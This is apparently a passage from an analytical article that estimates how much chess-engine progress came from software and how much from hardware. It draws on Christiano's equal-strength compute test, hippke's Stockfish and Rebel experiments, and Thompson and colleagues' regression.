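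In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine needs 1% of the old hardware to play evenly with the old engine, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to play evenly with the new one. The gain would be 100-fold by the first comparison and 10,000-fold by the second.

The two answers agree only if the engines' curves of strength against compute are parallel. They often aren't, because programmers design software for the machines they have. A modern engine may use ideas that help only after it has searched millions of positions, and an old engine may not benefit from that much search time. The match on old hardware measures improvement at the job the old engine was built for, while the match on new hardware also measures adaptation to larger computers.

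Christiano wanted the engines to have equal memory and no opening books or endgame tables. Knowledge that developers produced on large computers was also a problem, because producing it in the 1990s would have been impractical. A reader objected that this rules out the best modern engines, whose neural networks needed far more training compute than old hardware could supply. The test can still work for engines with neural networks, but it then measures only compute per move, so training compute should be reported separately.

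### A new engine on old computers

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by a researcher who posts as hippke, tested Stockfish 8 at the speeds of earlier computers in 10,000 simulated matches against slower copies of itself and older engines. Its rating fell from about 3,400 Elo to close to 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 personal computer. It fell to Kasparov's level, 2,850, at 68 million instructions a second, about the speed of a 486 processor sold in 1994. With this software, a desktop computer could have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue's victory.

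At 68 million instructions a second, a three-minute move takes 1.2 × 10¹⁰ instructions. Deep Blue used about 120,000 times as much computation by Hsu's count, or 170 times as much by its supercomputer rating. The post estimates the gain from better chess software at two to three orders of magnitude, but it compares Stockfish mainly with ordinary programs of the period.

The post gives an error of about 20% for its compute estimates, and matching them to calendar years can add as much as two years of uncertainty. The tests also kept memory constant, although a real 486 would have had much less. On the other hand, matches between copies of one engine tend to exaggerate differences in strength, so the slowed-down Stockfish may have been stronger than its rating indicates. The post also gives inconsistent figures for the speed at which Stockfish's rating drops to 3,000. The figure is a few billion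 instructions a second in one passage, but another implies about half the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium, which is roughly a tenth of the first figure.

Neural engines did worse on slow machines. Leela needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000, and the larger networks may not run on such machines. A comparison on 1990s hardware would therefore favour the hand-written engine, even though neural engines were ahead on modern hardware.

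### An old engine on a new computer

For the other half of the test, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) used Rebel 6, a leading commercial program of the 1990s. Rebel lost all 1,000 games in an overnight run against Stockfish 14, which shows that it was weaker but not by how much. In a larger run against Stockfish 13, on rented servers, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest. That result puts Rebel 941 rating points behind Stockfish 13, with an error of 63.

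To find the point of equal strength, hippke slowed Stockfish down instead. Stockfish 13 needed about 20,000 positions per move to match Rebel at 16 million, an 800-fold gain. This result is extended to the two matches Christiano described in the other two rows of the table.

| Match | Rebel 6, positions per move | Stockfish 13, positions per move | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel on a 1994 computer (estimated) | 90,000 | 6,000 to 11,000 | about 8- to 16-fold |
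| Rebel on a modern laptop (measured) | 16 million | 20,000 | 800-fold |
| Stockfish on a modern server (extrapolated) | 10¹⁵ | 17.5 million | about 70 million-fold |

The first row assumes that Stockfish loses 150 to 300 points each time its very small search is halved. The last row assumes that Rebel keeps gaining 36 points per doubling, its average gain between the old and new computers. Because gains per doubling usually shrink, even 70 million is probably too low. Rebel might never catch up, so "Not reached" is the safer entry.

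The estimate is much more stable when the engines are closer in date. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 30 to 35 times more compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with about 27 times fewer positions, although that test had only 10 games. Stockfish 3 was written when processors were already fast, so it could still make good use of extra time.

### How much came from hardware

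Researchers have long disputed whether chess programs improved mainly through faster computers or better software. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that computing power explains 88% of the variation in their strength. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or 73 per doubling. The compute that programs used grew 38% a year, which at 73 points per doubling accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points they gained each year.

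By contrast, hippke credits software with most of the improvement. A good processor in 2021 was about 8 times faster than one from 2013, and giving Stockfish 3 that much more compute closed 189 points of its gap to Stockfish 13. That is half of the 379-point gap on a public rating list, or 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests. For Rebel, about 200 times more compute closed 274 points of a 1,215-point gap, so hippke attributes 23% to compute and 77% to software.

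The percentages for Rebel depend on which change comes first, and they are based on giving the old program the new computer first. If the 1994 computer had instead received the new program first, and Stockfish 13 had searched the same 90,000 positions per move there, it would have scored about 2,900. This estimate starts from its strength at 20,000 positions, known from the match with Rebel, and adds the 96 points it gained on average per doubling above that. Software would then account for about 480 points, or 40%, and hardware for the remaining 60%. The software share would be somewhat higher if the first doublings add more points than later ones, as they usually do.

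Those falling returns also help to explain the dispute. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, hippke put the gain from doubling compute at about 300 points for very small searches, falling to 30 after about ten doublings. Engines usually run between these extremes, where a doubling adds about 70 points. Returns fall because looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions, and because strong engines draw more of their games, which leaves less room to improve. But the historical record in Thompson and colleagues' study looks like a straight line, because each generation of programmers wrote software that could use the larger computers of its time. This adaptation counts as hardware progress in a regression on compute alone, but as software progress when an old program is run on a new machine.

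Thompson and colleagues' 88% also isn't the share of progress that hardware alone would have produced. As with language models, compute and software improved together, so a regression can't cleanly separate their effects. The chess analysis also seems to measure compute by the number of positions searched. If so, code that examines positions faster would count as more computing power.

In the TalkChess forum thread *The future of computer chess*, mclane asked whether progress came from algorithms or hardware and suggested trying to beat an old program on its original 5 MHz chip. The thread lists four programs that Ed Schröder, the author of Rebel, wrote for that chip. Their ratings rose from 1,734 to 1,950 at the same clock speed, so software alone accounted for the 216-point gain. According to the thread, later processors' ability to address more memory made room for new techniques, such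 as tables of positions already searched. Another poster makes the same point about graphics processors and neural networks. In these cases, the new software was an improvement only because the new hardware existed, so the gain can't be cleanly divided between them.

### The transitions in one table

Each row below compares an older system with a newer one. The lifetime total assumes a billion moves at equal strength. "Frontier" means the compute that the leading systems used per move, whatever their strength.

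| Transition | Compute per move at equal strength | Training compute | Lifetime total | Total including teachers | Compute used at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue to Stockfish 8 | Fell | Cannot be determined | Fell | Fell | Cannot be determined |
| Stockfish 8 to AlphaZero | Rose | Rose | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13, with a small network | Fell | Cannot be determined | Fell | Fell | Rose |
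| Stockfish 16 to the searchless Transformer | Rose | Rose | Rose | Rose | Cannot be determined |
| AlphaZero to the searchless Transformer | Rose | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined |

**Deep Blue to Stockfish 8.** The compute per move needed to play at Kasparov's level fell whether Deep Blue's operations are counted by Hsu's figure or by the supercomputer rating. Even the smaller saving comes to about 2 × 10²¹ operations over a billion moves, and tuning Stockfish would have had to take more than 20,000 processor-years to cancel it. At the frontier, whether compute rose or fell depends on the count. Stockfish 8 on 64 threads used about 120 times fewer operations per move than Deep Blue by Hsu's figure, but 6 times more by the supercomputer rating.

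**Stockfish 8 to AlphaZero.** AlphaZero won 28 games of their 100-game match and drew the rest, a lead of about 100 points. Reducing its compute per move to Stockfish's level would take ten halvings of its search, so it could lose no more than 10 points per halving and still match Stockfish. Even the lowest return in hippke's estimate above is 30 points per doubling, so the compute per move needed to match Stockfish almost certainly rose. In one-second games, AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four of its nine hours of training, or about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Stockfish's tuning would have needed more than 50,000 processor-years to use that much compute. AlphaZero had no teacher, so its total including teachers equals its lifetime total. None of these columns includes the work of writing chess knowledge by hand, which AlphaZero avoided.

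The 32-fold gain from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 covers eight years of improvements, and the matches don't isolate the neural network's contribution. To match Stockfish 13 at four seconds a move, Stockfish 3 would need 124 more seconds per move, or about 3,900 years of machine time over a billion moves. Training the network and producing its teacher's judgements are very unlikely to have taken that long, since the judgements for Ruoss and colleagues' much larger network took 24 years of processor time. Computers also became 8 times faster over the same period, so an engine given the same number of seconds used more compute.

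**Stockfish 16 to the Transformer.** The Transformer is weaker than Stockfish but needs more operations per move. At Stockfish's level of play, the Transformer's entry would be "not reached". Stockfish's network was designed for speed on ordinary processors, so training it very probably took less than the Transformer's 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. If Stockfish's whole total is counted toward the Transformer, the total including teachers must have risen, because the Transformer's own training is added to it. The Transformer never led computer chess, so it has no figure in the last column.

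**AlphaZero to the Transformer.** AlphaZero's network alone scored 1,777, and 400 simulations raised this to 2,470. If the gain per doubling was constant in between, about 90 simulations would match the Transformer's 2,299 while using a quarter of the Transformer's compute per move. The Transformer took half as much training compute as AlphaZero, so by the break-even formula its total compute is lower up to about 6 billion moves. But AlphaZero was trained to a higher level, and a shorter training run with more simulations per move might also have reached 2,299. Nobody has measured how long that run would need to be. The teacher's own development is another unknown.

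### Why chess is easier to measure

Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and old and new systems can play each other, so comparing them doesn't require a chain of benchmarks. Stronger opponents keep the test from becoming too easy, although draws make differences between the best engines harder to see. Chess also has long records. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list from 1984 to 2018. By 2021, the list covered 155,019 games by 397 computers.

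These advantages may also make chess unrepresentative. A reader of Christiano's proposal argued that a problem with a long, steady record is by definition one that no single breakthrough solved. For a task that went from impossible to easy within a few years, the old method would have no rating to start from.

Chess ratings can still drift, because a rating only describes results against a particular group of opponents. The Transformer is an extreme case. It reached "grandmaster level" only against humans, with a rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess and 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: humans resign lost games that programs would play on, the two groups rarely play each other, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

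Stockfish's own tests exaggerate progress for a related reason. The gap between versions 3 and 13 is 631 points in those tests, compared with 379 on the list that includes many other engines. Combining lists can add another error if their scales differ. Rebel's 274-point gain from new hardware was calculated by subtracting a Swedish rating from the 1990s from one based on a modern list. If the modern list rates engines 100 points too high relative to the Swedish one, the gain drops to 174 points and the hardware share falls from 23% to 16%.

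When chess programs surpassed the best human player depends on the measure. Deep Blue beat the world champion 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, but six games are too few to establish a rating, and AI Impacts points out that the win doesn't show Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. On the Swedish rating list, a program first passed the highest human rating in 2006.

Measuring compute at equal strength avoids much of this trouble. If Stockfish 3 scores half the points against Stockfish 13 when given 32 times as much compute, the gain is 32-fold, whatever their ratings. The result could still differ against other opponents, so Christiano suggested checking it with a third engine.
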